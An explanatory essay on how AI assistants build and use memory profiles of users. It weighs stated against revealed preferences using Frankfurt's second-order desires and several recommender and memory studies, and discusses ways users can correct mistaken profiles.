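In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. She wants her desire not to take it to be the one that moves her, which Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He used the word "wanton" for someone who has no second-order volitions and follows whichever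 desire is strongest.

Not every hope is a second-order desire. Maya's wish to run a marathon is a first-order desire for something she would enjoy having done. Her rule about work email after eight expresses a second-order desire, because she wants her desire for a quiet evening to override her urge to check. So even an assistant designed to serve the person Maya wants to be should give the email rule much more weight than the marathon.

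One reason to listen to what people say they want is that their behaviour doesn't show which desires they endorse. Brown (2026) takes up this argument, which comes from the economist Amartya Sen, in *Recommended Selves*. Someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether she is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of buying another pack. People can also change, and an assistant that learned only from Maya's past orders would keep suggesting takeaways while she was trying to cook more.

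An experiment with 6,488 people gives this side some support. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommender systems that targeted either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. People clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideals, but felt better off and thought their time better spent. This suggests that clicks alone are a poor measure of what people value, though people can feel better off without changing their habits.

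The first argument for relying on behaviour is that it predicts what users will do better than their statements do. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), companies have widely dropped recommenders that used people's ratings because they were worse at predicting what users would do. The studies of exercise also showed that about half of the people who intend to be active don't follow through. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that people often can't explain their preferences, but argues for using both what people say and what they do.

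A user's stated aims can also be somebody else's. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents when she really wanted to paint. If she had told an assistant at twenty that she wanted to be a lawyer, the assistant would have helped her towards a life she came to regret. People can sometimes learn things from their own behaviour that they haven't yet acknowledged to themselves. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify were recommending to her.

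People's own forecasts sometimes predict what they will like better than their past behaviour does, though. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders trained for the study. The recommenders did as well as members or better on old films with many ratings.

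These members were predicting what they would like, whereas the exercise studies were about whether people would act. Maya may therefore be the better judge of whether she would enjoy Spanish, but her record of past evening classes may better predict whether she'll still be going in March.

The assistant can store both pictures in one record, such as "Would like to cook more; usually orders takeaway." It has to choose between them only when it answers. If Maya asks for help planning the week's meals, the plan should reflect her aim to cook more but stay realistic about her habits, with perhaps two home-cooked dinners instead of seven. If she comes home late and asks which Thai restaurant is still open, the assistant should name one.

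### Letting Maya correct the picture

The most direct remedy is a summary that Maya can read, with her own words beside each conclusion. If it reads "Runner, because on 3 November you said, 'I'd love to run a marathon one day'", she can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. The summary should also show which evidence came from her replies to the assistant's suggestions. The software should give those replies little weight unless she adds something new, such as "I wore the gloves on my run today".

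It also helps when an assistant gives its reasons in individual answers. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content aimed at conservative Muslims and concludes that she behaves like a conservative. The system may be choosing that content based on the part of London she lives in. An assistant that offered hotels near trails without saying why could leave Maya just as puzzled. If it said, "I chose these because I have you down as a runner," she could object.

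Her correction should then replace the mistake. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes assistants that keep a user's old views beside the new ones and mix them in their answers. Xiang and colleagues found that one memory system retrieved both the old and the updated preference in 98.6% of cases where a user had changed her mind, but a small model using it answered only 24% of those correctly. The software should also recheck everything it based on the mistake, including the hotels and the overtraining.

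A copied profile is harder to fix. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. In the demonstration Gaertner describes, the user pastes in a finished block of text. If that text described Maya as a runner, Gemini would receive that conclusion without the conversation about her knee, and correcting the original assistant wouldn't change the copy.

Keeping hopes out of unrelated answers would prevent much of the harm, but crude filters also remove useful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories very similar to the question, failures from unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but models failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%. When Xiang and colleagues told a model to use memory only when appropriate, it did better where memory conflicted with evidence, but its scores on tasks that needed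 personalisation fell by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse.

More specific instructions gave a better balance between the two kinds of failure. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine a prompt by trial and error, and the resulting prompt instructed models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. The rule of using a hope only when the user raises a related subject would keep the marathon out of answers about hotels or tiredness.

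### Do users notice?

Grush once ran a pretend investment for fun and told his AI assistant it was pretend. About six months later, while he was planning real investments, the assistant told him how much his fake stock had gained. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant said the AI treated them as "introverted" everywhere, although they were sometimes outgoing. They also said explicit corrections could help. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained of inaccurate memories and too much summarising, but some didn't know tools for managing memories existed.

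Somebody caught all of these errors, so we can't tell from them how many go unnoticed. Users probably miss many, because ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked and people have little reason to check them. Designers can't count on users to answer questions about themselves, either. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the site's prompts about films, and reviewing a profile takes more work. Reviewing may also become harder, since Grush reports that an activity log has largely replaced Gemini's simple list of memories.

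Researchers could measure this by asking people which mistakes they had noticed in their assistant's answers, then checking every record in the profile with them and counting the mistakes they had not noticed. They would also need to ask what was missing from the profile, because Maya could approve every record without remembering that her Spanish classes should be there.
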